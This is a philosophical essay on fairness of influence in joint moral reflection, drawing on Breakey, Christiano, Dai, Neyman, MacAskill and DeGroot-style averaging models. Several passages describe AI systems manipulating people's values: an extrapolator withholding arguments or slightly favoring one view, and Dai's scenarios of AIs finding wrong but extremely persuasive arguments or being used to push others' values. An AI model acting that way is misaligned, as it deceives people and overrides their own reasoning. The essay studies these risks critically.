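Deliberative democrats have several replies. In a dialogue by Young, one of them argues that organizers can structure a discussion so that social inequality matters less, and an activist answers that this conceals an inequality people ought to see. *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges* (Talisse, 2005) defends the deliberative side and challenges the activist in return. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) propose judging deliberation by its goals in each context, since it is neither the only goal of politics nor the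 only desirable means. Some deliberative theorists have also made concessions. Lupia and Norton credit a "second generation" of them with accepting emotion as a source of truth and clarifying conflict as a proper aim.

We also need to decide what to compare deliberation with. Elster, who largely sympathizes with Habermas despite his objections, notes that the preferences people bring to a vote have often been distorted already, like those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. A society that counted votes without deliberating would be counting many preferences of that kind. This is a good defense of deliberation in politics, but a weaker defense of joint idealization, where the alternative is for each person to reflect alone. Ines could discover this kind of distortion in her own preferences by herself.

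### Choosing which true arguments to give

Everything Marek told Ines was true, and his argument about the mice was sound as far as it went. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a persuader can wrong someone in just this way. He defines "rational manipulation" by five conditions, and Marek meets all of them:

- he is trying to persuade Ines of something;
- he sincerely thinks that it is true and well supported;
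- he knows of a genuine consideration that she might count against it;
- he deliberately leaves this out, because he fears it would mislead her;
- she has no compelling reason to expect him to do so.

According to Breakey, this disregards Ines's consent, because she would want to hear everything she considers relevant. It also fails what he calls a "sunlight test", since it works only while she doesn't know about it. And it puts Marek's reasoning in place of hers on a question that is hers to settle, even if he is the better reasoner. Her new belief is also fragile, because the missing reply could overturn it. In ordinary life she might come across that reply a year later and change her mind. But if an AI has already set the farming rules by then, it will be too late for her change of mind to affect them.

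Breakey allows many kinds of selection. A persuader may put the best points first, since nobody has time to say everything. People also know that lawyers in court and salespeople give one side of a case. Marek is a lawyer, but Ines is talking to him as a friend. Breakey similarly describes a car seller whose best friend needs a car and expects frank advice. A joint idealization could make expectations clear by telling everyone which people are acting as advocates. If people had as many years as they needed, lack of time would not excuse an omission.

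The extrapolator's choices are harder to judge by these conditions. Suppose it presents the easiest arguments first. It isn't arguing for a thesis, so it is not manipulating anyone in Breakey's sense. But the argument about the mice takes one sentence and the reply to it takes a page, so Ines may settle on an answer before she gets to the reply. Breakey is concerned with what a persuader does on purpose, but influence can also be unequal because of a choice that nobody thought of as taking sides.

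An extrapolator might also hide an argument because it is confident the argument is bad. Breakey accepts that rare, urgent cases with very high stakes may justify manipulation, and few stakes are higher than the values an advanced AI will follow. But he warns that persuaders tend to overrate their own rationality, and that state authorities who suppress misleading truths may come to suppress unwelcome ones too. An extrapolator would have more control over what people hear than any government has had, so the exception would be most dangerous if an extrapolator used it.

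### Why later approval proves little

Years later, Ines says that Marek did her a favor. Lupia and Norton note that real agreement and pressured agreement often look alike. Her approval would help tell them apart if Marek had changed only her view of farming, but he may also have changed how she judges arguments.

Before Ines met Marek, she took the horror she felt in the slaughterhouse as evidence that something was wrong there. Suppose he persuades her that a moral feeling counts only if she can state a consistent principle behind it. She now approves of what he did because she judges it by the standard he gave her, under which she had no good reason for her old view. By her old standard, he talked her out of her best evidence.

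As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90 out of 100 people approve afterwards when they were persuaded fairly, but only 30 out of 100 do when they were persuaded unfairly and their standards were left alone. If fair and unfair persuasion were equally likely to begin with, Ines's approval raises the chance that she was persuaded fairly from 50% to 75% (90 out of 120). If unfair persuaders also shift people's standards, so that 90 out of 100 of their listeners approve as well, the chance stays at 50%, and an observer can't learn from her approval whether she was persuaded fairly, even if it is sincere.

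The standards Ines had at the start may be too bad to use for judging whether influence over her is fair. For example, a man who grew up believing that it is a sin to doubt his elders would reject every good argument against them. Asking for Ines's approval at each step isn't enough either. She might approve of every small change by the standards she held the day before, and after a thousand days hold standards that would have appalled her at the start, though a good moral education can also change someone in this way.

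Influence can also be unfair when the person sincerely holds the resulting value. Elster discusses the idea that people who keep praising the common good in public eventually come to care about it. One explanation is that they adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. He warns against relying on this, since preferences formed that way are not really the person's own. For example, Ines might say she agrees with Marek to end a tiring evening, and by spring she might believe what she said.

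An extrapolator could apply Yudkowsky's idea of spread to Ines's standards as well as to her views. If she ends up approving of the standards of whichever skilled speaker she meets, the extrapolator should disregard her approval. As before, this test would miss any bias that all the speakers share.

### Discovery or mere agreement

How much unfair influence matters also depends on whether there is a moral truth for Ines, Marek and Joan to discover. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realists are right, the three may have discovered whether killing animals for food is wrong, much as the friends discovered the correct total of the bill. Marek's greater influence would then be welcome if better arguments tend to win, but harmful if some values spread regardless of merit.

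A realist still has reason to care how people came to agree. When three people get the same total for a bill, their agreement is better evidence that the total is right if they added it up separately than if two of them copied the third. Similarly, if Ines and Joan both took their view from Marek, their agreement adds little evidence that he is right. It adds more if each of them examined his reasons and could have found a mistake.

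Other philosophers deny there is any such fact to discover. On their view, Marek can't defend himself by saying he led Ines to the truth. He can say he removed an inconsistency she would have wanted to remove, which is a claim about her own values. If that claim is false, he has only made her more like himself. His methods then matter more, because the result can't justify what he did.

Habermas hoped to explain the validity of moral norms through discussion itself, appealing only to people's ability to reason and communicate. If a norm is valid because people would accept it in an ideal discussion, then unfair influence lowers the chance of finding the right answer, and an agreement that depends on such influence also gives no reason to think the answer is right. Marshall mentions the more awkward possibility that a group's commitments might partly make its moral beliefs true. Loyalty to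 the group could then be a real reason for belief, and Ines would not clearly be mistaken to go along with the others.

Estlund takes no side on whether ideal discussion discovers the truth or creates it, and his case for offsetting unequal power doesn't depend on the answer. The answer matters more when people still disagree after a long and fair discussion. A realist would say that at least one of them is probably mistaken, and that further talk might show who. If there is no fact to find, the disagreement may accurately reflect what each of them values. Lupia and Norton suggest that people should sometimes leave these differences open and protect them through institutions such as federalism. Ines, Marek and Joan might then live under different farming rules instead of talking until only one view remained.

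## Persuasion as a danger to long-run moral reflection

Marek needed a few weeks to change Ines's mind. Some writers on AI worry that something similar could happen to a whole society over a much longer time. They mostly have in mind living people reflecting with powerful AI at hand, rather than imagined people inside a procedure like CEV. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted one version of such reflection, the "long reflection". *peterbarnett's Shortform* quotes MacAskill describing it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life is. An extrapolator that modelled people reflecting together would be forecasting something much like this, so the same things could go wrong in the forecast.

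### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and working through disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition pushes people toward whichever ideologies spread best, instead of letting them deliberate and adopt views they really believe.

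In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob are competing but don't yet know what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked it out. But the truce would have to cover economic growth as well as fighting, since growth could give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thinks that would be hard to achieve. Instead, each could hand the competing over to an AI that makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob could then think at their own pace and later tell their AIs what to do with the resources. If the AIs are good enough, the contest has little effect on what Alice and Bob conclude. The plan needs AIs that do what their owners want, because an AI with other goals might compete with its own owner.

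Persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice has good reasons to talk to Bob, because he knows things she doesn't and can give her the best arguments for a view he takes seriously. Christiano also thinks that contact with other people helps us stay sane. But the same conversations let each of them try to win the other over by filtering what they say, misleading, or playing on fears. If Alice suspects Bob of this, she has a reason to make herself smarter as fast as possible, even if she would rather go slowly. Christiano offers no clean solution and doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob could reflect separately for a long time, but either might turn hostile in the meantime.

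A joint idealization would have the same difficulty. The extrapolator could leave money and armies out of the imagined world so that nobody could buy or force Ines's agreement, but leaving out persuasion would also remove much of what people learn from one another.

Power can also distort a conversation even when nobody manipulates anyone. Suppose Alice and Bob are still talking when it becomes clear that Bob's AI has won the contest. Earlier, both would have promised to treat the loser with respect, since neither knew who would lose, but now Bob has less reason to promise anything. Christiano also expects some people to oppose decoupling deliberation from competition. Limits on buying ads or shouting at people would hurt those who have money to spend or whose positions sound best in a shouting match, so they may use these advantages while they can.

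### Two guesses about the cost

One benefit of competition is that if Bob's community has such bad habits of thought that it keeps getting facts wrong, it will normally lose ground to communities that get them right. That pressure disappears once AIs protect Bob's resources whatever he believes. Christiano finds this scary, but on balance he still favors decoupling.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, was more worried. He replied that perhaps very few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He thinks today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up economically. Without that pressure, he thinks, standards could drift the way clothing fashions do, since people partly use beliefs to signal things about themselves.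 He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by well over 50%.

Christiano guessed at a loss of about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% from hard ones. Competition might halve the loss from the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. His main worry about the easy failures is that people will lock in a mediocre view, and he thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of that risk. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

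The numbers reflect a disagreement about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai asked why Christiano expected almost everyone to "snap out of" them eventually. He described people close to him who had become sure that the 2020 American election had been stolen, and said he could not change their minds. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would be permanent and widespread. Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of permanence, since nobody can see the far future. A few bad years in politics can't settle the question. Neither man derived his figure from a model, and both figures cover every kind of bad deliberation, including the mistakes people make alone. They therefore don't measure how much would be lost because some people persuade better than others.

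### Viral values and traps

The most precise account of the danger comes from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He wrote *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* as a memo in January 2024. He imagines a "perfect" reflective process, one that an outside observer would agree had gone well, and compares other value systems with the one a person would reach through it:

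- A value system is good for a person if it is at least half as good as the one they would reach through perfect reflection.
- It is bad for them if it is at most 1% as good.
- It is viral for them if merely considering it gives them a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently.
- It is a trap for them if it is both viral and bad.

Neyman wants a majority of people to consider at least one good value system within the next billion years, and fewer than half of those people to consider a trap. The first goal requires something like a duty to listen. People should consider someone else's value system if it might be much better than their own, because otherwise they will settle on their final values too early. But considering a trap makes a person likely to fall into it. Neyman expects the best ideas to be viral too, so people would somehow have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without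 considering either.

Suppose the extrapolator shows Ines value systems picked at random, of which one in 500 is good for her and one in 1,000 is a trap. After 100 value systems, the chance that she has seen a good one is 18%, and the chance that she has seen a trap is about 10%. After 1,000, the chances are 86% and 63%, ignoring the possibility that a trap ends her search early. Seeing more value systems helps her only if something keeps the traps away from her. Neyman suggests several remedies, such as having an AI screen arguments before people hear them.

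One reader of the memo proposed a narrower duty to listen, covering only value systems that allow further listening. That would exclude a creed that forbids its followers to consider anything else. The reader suspected that this rule would still admit subtler traps, but did not know what they would look like. One possibility is a creed that permits listening but teaches people to find every rival ridiculous.

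Marek's argument about the mice isn't viral in Neyman's sense, because it took weeks to work and a good reply could still undo it. Neyman's definitions better fit something like the brain-hacking spirals in Yudkowsky's example. He adds that less viral ideas could also destroy much of the future's value, but he sets no threshold for them, and ordinary eloquence would fall into that group. No one could use the definitions to check a real idea either, since that would require knowing where perfect reflection leads.

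### Do better values spread better?

The dilemma is serious only if many viral values are bad. Neyman expects better values to spread somewhat more, since it is generally easier to convince people of truths than of falsehoods. But he thinks the link is weak and might even reverse among the most viral ideas. He cites Christianity and Islam, which have billions of believers. He thinks this is partly because missionaries had superior technology, but also in significant part because the religions themselves spread well. He considers history's most viral ideas okay but not great. He offers little further argument, and asks why anyone would expect the vast majority of viral values not to be bad.

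The strength of the link between virality and goodness matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the two follow a joint bell curve, and call an idea excellent if it is at least three standard deviations above average in goodness. An idea four standard deviations above average in virality, about the top one in 30,000, has a 63% chance of being excellent if the correlation is 0.8, but only about a 1% chance if it is 0.2. Both correlations are positive, so it isn't enough to show that good ideas have some advantage in spreading.

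History is a poor guide to the real figure. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people today judge the past by the values that won, so history will naturally seem to have improved. Some values also spread through force rather than appeal. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, even though the rejection of slavery looks like a good idea that spread widely. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

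Another of their points applies to Ines. Much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, though people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. A good cause may therefore spread poorly because those it would help can't argue for it. No animal takes part in the conversation between Ines, Marek and Joan, so Marek's persuasive advantage over Ines also puts the animals at a disadvantage.

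Until now, ideas have also had to pass through human minds and leave enough people alive to repeat them. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the example that no cake recipe kills the cook. AI weakens this limit because machines can now pass ideas to one another. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea it took from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and the story ended up in AI training data. In a joint idealization the limit might vanish entirely, since the extrapolator need not let anyone starve for holding a foolish view. Experience also corrects values less readily than it corrects factual beliefs.

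Better rules for discussion might strengthen the link. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, MacAskill says one condition for a good future is collective deliberation that lets better arguments win over time. Dai answers that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He also thinks morality is largely a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because talking about status lowers their own. If he is right, Joan's effect on Ines is typical, and the group would be slow to discuss it.

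### Ideas that spread and people who spread them

An idea can take over without anyone trying to spread it. Neyman describes a value system whose followers must not consider changing their values. People today are too inconsistent to obey it perfectly, but with mind control technology they might, and then they would still hold it long after its inventor had lost interest. Marek poses a different kind of danger, because he wants Ines to agree with him and looks for whatever will persuade her.

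Dai has argued that AI could make both dangers worse. An AI that sincerely tries to help people find out what they value might search through so many arguments that it hits on one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. He compares this to the specially altered images that fool image-recognition software. He also argues that people could use their AIs to deliberately push other people's values in a direction that benefits themselves. The attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has changed, but the defender has no clear way to tell manipulation from useful information. As AI labor becomes cheaper, even people with little money or power become worth targeting.

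People can defend themselves by stopping to reason explicitly when a conclusion feels wrong. Dai thinks this often works against human persuaders but doubts it would work against something that searches much harder for weaknesses.

He also thinks that this contest favors people who are sure of simple values. They can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds while they keep persuading everyone else. Uncertain people can't do the same without giving up the chance to learn. A duty to listen would therefore put most of its risk on open-minded people, unless somebody also enforced it on the dogmatic.

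An extrapolator could weaken the motive to persuade by not telling people that their conversation will determine what a powerful AI does. Marek would then gain less by persuading the others. But people who know more and think faster might work it out, and secrecy wouldn't stop ideas that spread without anyone promoting them. Rules against manipulation have the same limit, because they only cover what people do deliberately. They can forbid Marek to hold back a reply, but they can't stop an idea from spreading because it is catchy.

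### Would people who reflect agree?

If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, persuasion might only change how quickly they got there. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it.

People today agree that health and wealth are valuable, but both are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them while having different goals. With better technology, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would start to want very different lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may end up much further apart after they do more.

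MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument doesn't depend on whether there are moral truths. If there are, they would probably seem alien to most people, so people might avoid learning them or learn them and not care. If there are none, even two people who want as much pleasure as possible would still need to agree on which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people's reflection should settle such questions the same way. They also list false ideas with great memetic power among the things that could prevent a good outcome even if people would otherwise agree.

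MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than before that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AIs would not. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to need something like this to be true, since it relies on agreement among humans. But the AI he describes could still act on partial agreement, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking about the much more detailed agreement that a nearly ideal future would require.

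Their argument gives a reason to be suspicious of unanimity. Suppose people disagree widely after reflecting separately but all agree after reflecting together. Some of that agreement may come from corrected mistakes. On questions that remain open even when everyone has the facts and reasons right, it must come from something else, and the obvious candidates are the skill, status and numbers of the people involved. Even modesty could produce such agreement. People who regarded each other as equally rational might treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and defer to a survey of everyone's views. The largest group would then have the most influence, and Ines would give way to Marek and Joan before either had made an argument.

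Will MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. Most of his optimism comes from the chance that people with different values will trade, so that environmentalists keep the Earth, for example, while utilitarians settle distant galaxies. His guess looks far gloomier than Christiano's partly because it covers every reason the future might fall short, while Christiano counted only failures of deliberation.

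Dai has since said that he is about as pessimistic as MacAskill, though he is reluctant to give a number. He fears that AIs will become better at convincing people of plausible ideas than at making real progress in philosophy. *Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what counts as good philosophical reasoning. Dai thinks that even if AIs don't seize power, at least one of the major remaining risks will require a pause in AI development, perhaps for decades.

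Others hope AIs will do the reflecting better than people can. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange about AI and ethics, one participant argues that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped what it means to be good rather than merely copying human values. If so, very different minds might find the same values. But these models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence of this than agreement between minds that developed separately.

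*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further and proposes letting such AIs make most high-stakes decisions once people have tested them thoroughly. It argues that humans are unlikely to answer the hardest moral questions themselves, and that if an AI gave them the answers, they might not believe it or care. A Forethought podcast on the proposal raises the worry that smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values. If people select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them, they could lock in mediocre values.

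The proposal also has to choose between separate and joint reflection. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to decide like a parliament in which each view gets seats in proportion to the share of ideally reflective humans who would hold it. If Ines, Marek and Joan had reflected separately, a ban on animal farming would get a third of the seats, but if they had reflected together, it would get none.

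## Mathematical models of how influence spreads

The ban lost its seats in that parliament because Ines changed her mind. How much Marek and Joan each shape her final view depends on how people respond to one another. The simplest assumption is that people average what they hear.

### Repeated averaging

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's view is a number. In every round, people replace their own number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, giving more weight to people they trust more. In symbols, x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) is the list of views after t rounds and W is a table whose rows show how each person divides up their trust. Each row adds up to 1, and the table stays the same from round to round.

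Suppose the number is the priority that cheap food should have over animal welfare, from 0 to 100. Joan starts at 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, Ines and Marek both start at 0. They admire Joan, and she mostly trusts herself:

| | Trust in Joan | Trust in Ines | Trust in Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ines | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Marek | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

After one round Joan is at 80 and the others are at 40. After two rounds they are at 72 and 56, and after three at 68.8 and 62.4. The gap shrinks by 60% every round, and all three settle at 66.7. An equally weighted average of their starting views would be 33.3.

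The final view is the sum of the starting views, each multiplied by that person's influence weight. Joan's weight is 2/3, and Ines and Marek have 1/6 each. These weights can be found without running the conversation. If p is the list of influence weights, applying it to the starting views must give the same final view as applying it to the views one round later. That holds for every possible set of starting views only if pW = p. For Joan, 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4 = 2/3. A person's influence is the trust she receives, with trust from influential people counting for more. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank web pages.

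*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives two conditions under which such a group always reaches agreement. Everyone must pay attention to everyone else, at least indirectly through other people. The group must also not get caught in a loop. For example, two people who each adopt the other's last view will swap views forever. One person who gives some weight to her own view is enough to prevent this. The influence of others then keeps raising the lowest view and lowering the highest, so the gap between them closes.

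Joan owes her influence partly to the others' admiration and partly to her own stubbornness, because people in this model gain influence by giving less weight to others' views. If Ines and Marek admired her as much as before, her influence weight would fall to 40% if she trusted herself 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, and rise to 95% if she trusted herself 0.98 and the others 0.01 each.

A source that never changes its view eventually gets all the influence, however little people trust it. If everyone gives such a source 1% of their trust in each round, it accounts for half of everyone's view after 69 rounds and for 95% after 300. An extrapolator that slightly favored one view in everything it showed people could have this effect over a long imagined lifetime.

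### Equal influence and a lost minority

In a group of 100 people who all trust one another equally, each person's number is how strict they think the rules on animal farming should be, from 0 for no rules to 100 for a ban. If ninety people start at 0 and ten start at 100, everyone is at 10 after one round and stays there.

Each person has an influence weight of exactly 1/100, so nobody dominated this conversation. But all 100 people now want light regulation, so there is no firm minority left for an aggregation rule to protect, however much the rule favors strong feelings.

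The ten still benefited from the conversation. A majority vote on the starting views would have chosen no rules, while a vote after the conversation chooses 10. Joint reflection can therefore give a minority a better result than being outvoted would, even when it leaves nobody holding the minority's view.

### Should rational people converge?

DeGroot's model can be used to describe what people do. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner made the stronger claim that rational people ought to converge in this way. They read the trust table as a record of how much people respect one another's expertise.

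Suppose Ines respects Joan's judgment but disagrees with her. Ines then believes that Joan is usually right about such questions but wrong about this one. She can ease the tension by moving toward Joan's view in proportion to her respect for Joan's judgment. After one round they are closer but still disagree, so Ines has the same reason to move again, and this continues until they agree. If Ines refuses to move, she is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which Lehrer considers dogmatic. He concludes that people who have shared their information, aren't dogmatic and understand the mathematics can't go on disagreeing.

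This would be very convenient for joint idealization, since it would make consensus the expected result of reflecting well. But Goodin (2001), in *Consensus Interruptus*, attacks Lehrer's proof because it would also count against anyone who held out. If all reasonable people of goodwill and patience eventually agree, then anyone who doesn't must lack reason, goodwill or patience, and the majority has an excuse for intolerance. A designer who accepted the proof might take Ines's lasting objection as a sign that the extrapolation was faulty, and run it for longer.

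The charge of dogmatism is also circular. Ines could show respect for Joan by asking for her reasons and going through them carefully. If she finds a mistake, she can keep her own view. Only someone who already thinks respect means averaging has to describe this as giving Joan a weight of zero.

Even if Ines should average once, it is hard to see why she should do it again. When Joan moves from 100 to 80, Ines learns that the others influenced Joan, but nothing new about animals or food. If she moves a second time, she counts her respect for the same opinion twice. Ines meant to give Joan 0.4 of her trust, but repeated averaging leaves her with a view that is two-thirds Joan's.

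Lehrer and Wagner also suggest that the first round could express respect for people's views on the question, the second respect for their views on who is an expert, the third respect for their views on who can spot an expert, and so on. A round or two is reasonable, because Marek may know better than Ines which doctors to trust. But hardly anyone has the opinions needed for a tenth round, which under the formula can alter the result as much as the first.

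Mutual respect also doesn't determine which formula people should use to combine their views. Two people at 10 and 90 who respect each other equally meet at 50 if they take the ordinary average, and at 30 if they multiply the two numbers and take the square root. The model might still be a good rule for special cases. For example, *Consensual Decision-Making Among Epistemic Peers* (Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger, 2009) derives equal weights from it for equally competent judges. As a general account of how ideal people reason with one another, the model assumes more than its supporters have justified.

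### Counting the same opinion twice

If real people repeatedly average their opinions with other people's, they are probably making a mistake. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, work out the consequences of this mistake, which they call "persuasion bias". People fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. If Marek tells Ines something, and Joan repeats it to her after hearing it from Marek, Ines treats this as two pieces of evidence.

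Influence then depends on how well connected people are as well as how accurate they are. Suppose ten people each talk only to an organizer. In every round, each of them averages her own view with the organizer's, while the organizer takes an equal average of all eleven views. Although the organizer gives their own view no extra weight, their influence weight is 11/31, about 35%, while everyone else's is 2/31, about 6%. Influence weights are equal only when each person receives as much trust in total as she gives, and here the organizer receives far more.

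The ten are counting some views more than once, an error they could in principle correct. By the second round, the organizer's view already includes each of theirs. When they average with it again, they count both their own views and the organizer's starting view again. If all eleven started with equally good information about a fact, each starting view should count for 1/11.

DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias reduces disagreements on many issues to a single left-right line. Suppose people's views on farming, taxes and prisons are unrelated at first, and each person trusts the same people on all three. Differences fade faster within a circle of friends than between circles. After a while, the remaining disagreement on each issue is between the same two circles, so someone's view on taxes predicts her view on farming. An extrapolator that stopped the conversation at this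 point would find two camps and might take them for a deep conflict of values, even though the camps reflect who had been talking to whom.

People in experiments don't follow the model exactly. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, had participants communicate repeatedly through a network and found that influence depended on listening to many others as well as on being heard by many. People may give extra weight to someone who has heard many opinions, which would be sensible if she passes on what she has learned. Corazzini and colleagues treat persuasion bias as an extreme case of a more general rule, and an organizer would have a lot of influence under either rule.

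### When a crowd gets the facts right

A group of naive averagers can still reach the truth. Golub and Jackson suppose that there is a correct number and that each person starts with it plus an independent random error with mean zero. They call a growing society "wise" if everyone's final view gets arbitrarily close to the correct number as more people join. They prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks toward zero.

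The reason is that averaging cancels errors only if no single error counts for too much. With weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and errors of similar size, Joan, Ines and Marek together are only as accurate as two people who count equally. If one person in a larger group always has 10% of the influence and the rest share the remainder equally, the group is never more accurate than 100 people who count equally, even with millions of members.

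A small group can do the same damage as one person. Golub and Jackson show that a society isn't wise if some group of limited size always gets at least a fixed share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. Suppose the correct number is 0 and everyone knows it except a famous family, who all believe 1. If everyone else gives the family at least 5% of their trust, their estimates will all be 0.05 or higher after one round. The family now hears better views than its own and may improve. But a family with enough influence to bring everyone back to 0 also had enough to lead them away from it, so part of the error remains.

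Wisdom can also fail when some groups receive much more attention than they give, or when some small groups pay too little attention to the rest of society. How quickly people agree makes no difference, so an extrapolator couldn't use the speed of agreement to judge whether they had found the right answer.

This is the most encouraging of the mathematical results for joint idealization, because people's influence can be unequal as long as nobody keeps a substantial share as the group grows. But it depends on errors that average out to zero. The 100 equals who settled at 10 had no dominant member, and their answer could still be badly wrong if most of them had grown up with the same prejudice. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct number for people's views to scatter around. If there is no moral truth, small influence weights can make a joint result less dependent on any one person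 but not more accurate.

### People who listen only to similar views

Everyone in DeGroot's model keeps listening to people who disagree with them, however strongly. In bounded-confidence models, people average only the views that are close enough to their own. In the best-known version, by the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause, each person averages, with equal weight, her own view and all others within a fixed distance of it each round.

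Suppose people influence each other only within a distance of 30, and four people start at 0, 25, 75 and 100. The first two meet at 12.5 and the last two at 87.5, where they stay because the pairs are too far apart to influence each other. Adding a fifth person at 50 leads to consensus instead. She never moves, but the people on either side of her gradually come within reach of one another, and after five rounds all five are at 50.

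Bounded confidence would have preserved the view of the minority of ten. At 100, they are too far from the other ninety for anyone to move, so the extrapolator ends up with both views. If the ten had started at 25 instead, the two groups would have been close enough to influence each other, and everyone would be at 2.5 after one round. Bounded confidence therefore protects people with extreme views better than people with moderate ones. It also depends on the majority ignoring arguments that it finds strange, a flaw that idealization is supposed to remove. If better reflection makes people willing to consider more distant views, the distance over which they influence each other grows, and the model behaves more like DeGroot's. Disagreement can also survive in models where people stay attached to their starting views.

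None of these models can represent a person who seriously considers a view far from their own without moving toward it, because the models treat listening to someone and moving toward her view as the same thing.

### Small groups and strong preferences

Influence can help a group find out who cares most. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) measure how much it helps. They place voters and options in a space where a shorter distance means a voter likes an option more. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from all the voters. A voting rule uses only people's rankings of the options, so it may choose a worse one. Its "distortion" is the largest possible ratio of the chosen option's total distance to the best option's, so a perfect rule would have a distortion of 1.

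Without discussion, no voting rule can guarantee less than 3 unless it uses chance. Suppose 100 people choose between a ban on animal farming and welfare standards, which are one unit apart. Fifty are exactly at the ban. The other fifty are almost exactly halfway between the two and lean very slightly toward standards. The rankings are tied, so a rule might choose standards, for a total distance of about 75, three times the roughly 25 that the ban would have given. The rule can't avoid this problem by choosing the ban, because the rankings would be the same if the strong preferences were on the other side, and then the ban would be the worse choice.

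Goel and colleagues then let small random groups discuss the options two at a time. In one of their models, each group chooses the option with the smaller total distance from its members. In the example, even one strong supporter of the ban can outweigh two people who are nearly indifferent. A random group of three includes at least one strong supporter seven times out of eight, so the ban wins easily. The procedure counts the groups' decisions and picks the option that beats the most others. With groups of three, this lowers the guaranteed distortion to 2.78. In another model, an option's chance of winning within a group is proportional to the total strength of feeling behind it. Groups of four then guarantee a distortion of at most 1.91, whereas no rule that uses chance but no discussion can guarantee less than 2.11. In both models, the distortion approaches 1 as the groups get larger.

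The guarantee depends on the details of the procedure. In the first model, groups of two guarantee only about 4.41, which is worse than the best rules achieve without discussion. If each group names its favorite among all the options instead of comparing two, the limit returns to 3 for any fixed group size, because every group might pick an option that suits only its own members.

These results give an argument for letting people influence one another, but they assume that persuasive power comes from strength of feeling. In the example, Ines would win over people who hardly care, but Marek's skill and Joan's status have nothing to do with how much they care. When Goel and colleagues make changes of opinion depend less on strength of feeling, the guarantees get worse and move toward the result of picking one person at random and doing whatever that person wants.

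The calculation also measures the outcome by people's original distances. If Marek talks Ines out of her objection, the total still includes her loss. A joint idealization would use the values she ended up with, so it would count no loss. The 2025 result is therefore closer to a better aggregation rule than to a model of people changing one another's values.

### What a number leaves out

Averaging works well for estimates of a quantity, but less well for moral views. If Joan ranks strict welfare standards last, a compromise with Ines between a ban and no rules would give Joan the option she likes least. Principles are even harder to average. Someone who thinks that animals have a right not to be killed can't compromise by giving animals half a right. Golub and Jackson point out that a view could be a list of numbers instead of one, but people would still be averaging each number with other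 people's.

Models in which people exchange arguments rather than numbers are closer to real conversation. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* describes a computer simulation of groups whose members have conflicting interests and limited information. "Advocates" pass on arguments for whatever they think benefits them. "Diplomats" do the same, but sometimes argue for a second-best option to avoid disagreement. Such groups can reach a consensus that would turn into fundamental disagreement if everyone had complete information. For joint idealization, this suggests that the extrapolator should give people the relevant facts before they talk, so that they don't agree only because nobody has mentioned what divides them.

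DeGroot's model also keeps everyone's trust fixed, a limit that Golub and Jackson acknowledge. If Ines found out that Marek had held back a reply that would have convinced her, she would trust him less. Trust can also grow if people admire whoever wins arguments. Marek's first win would then make his second easier, and his influence weight would no longer depend only on the trust he started with. The three friends could then reach quite different results depending on which question they discussed first.

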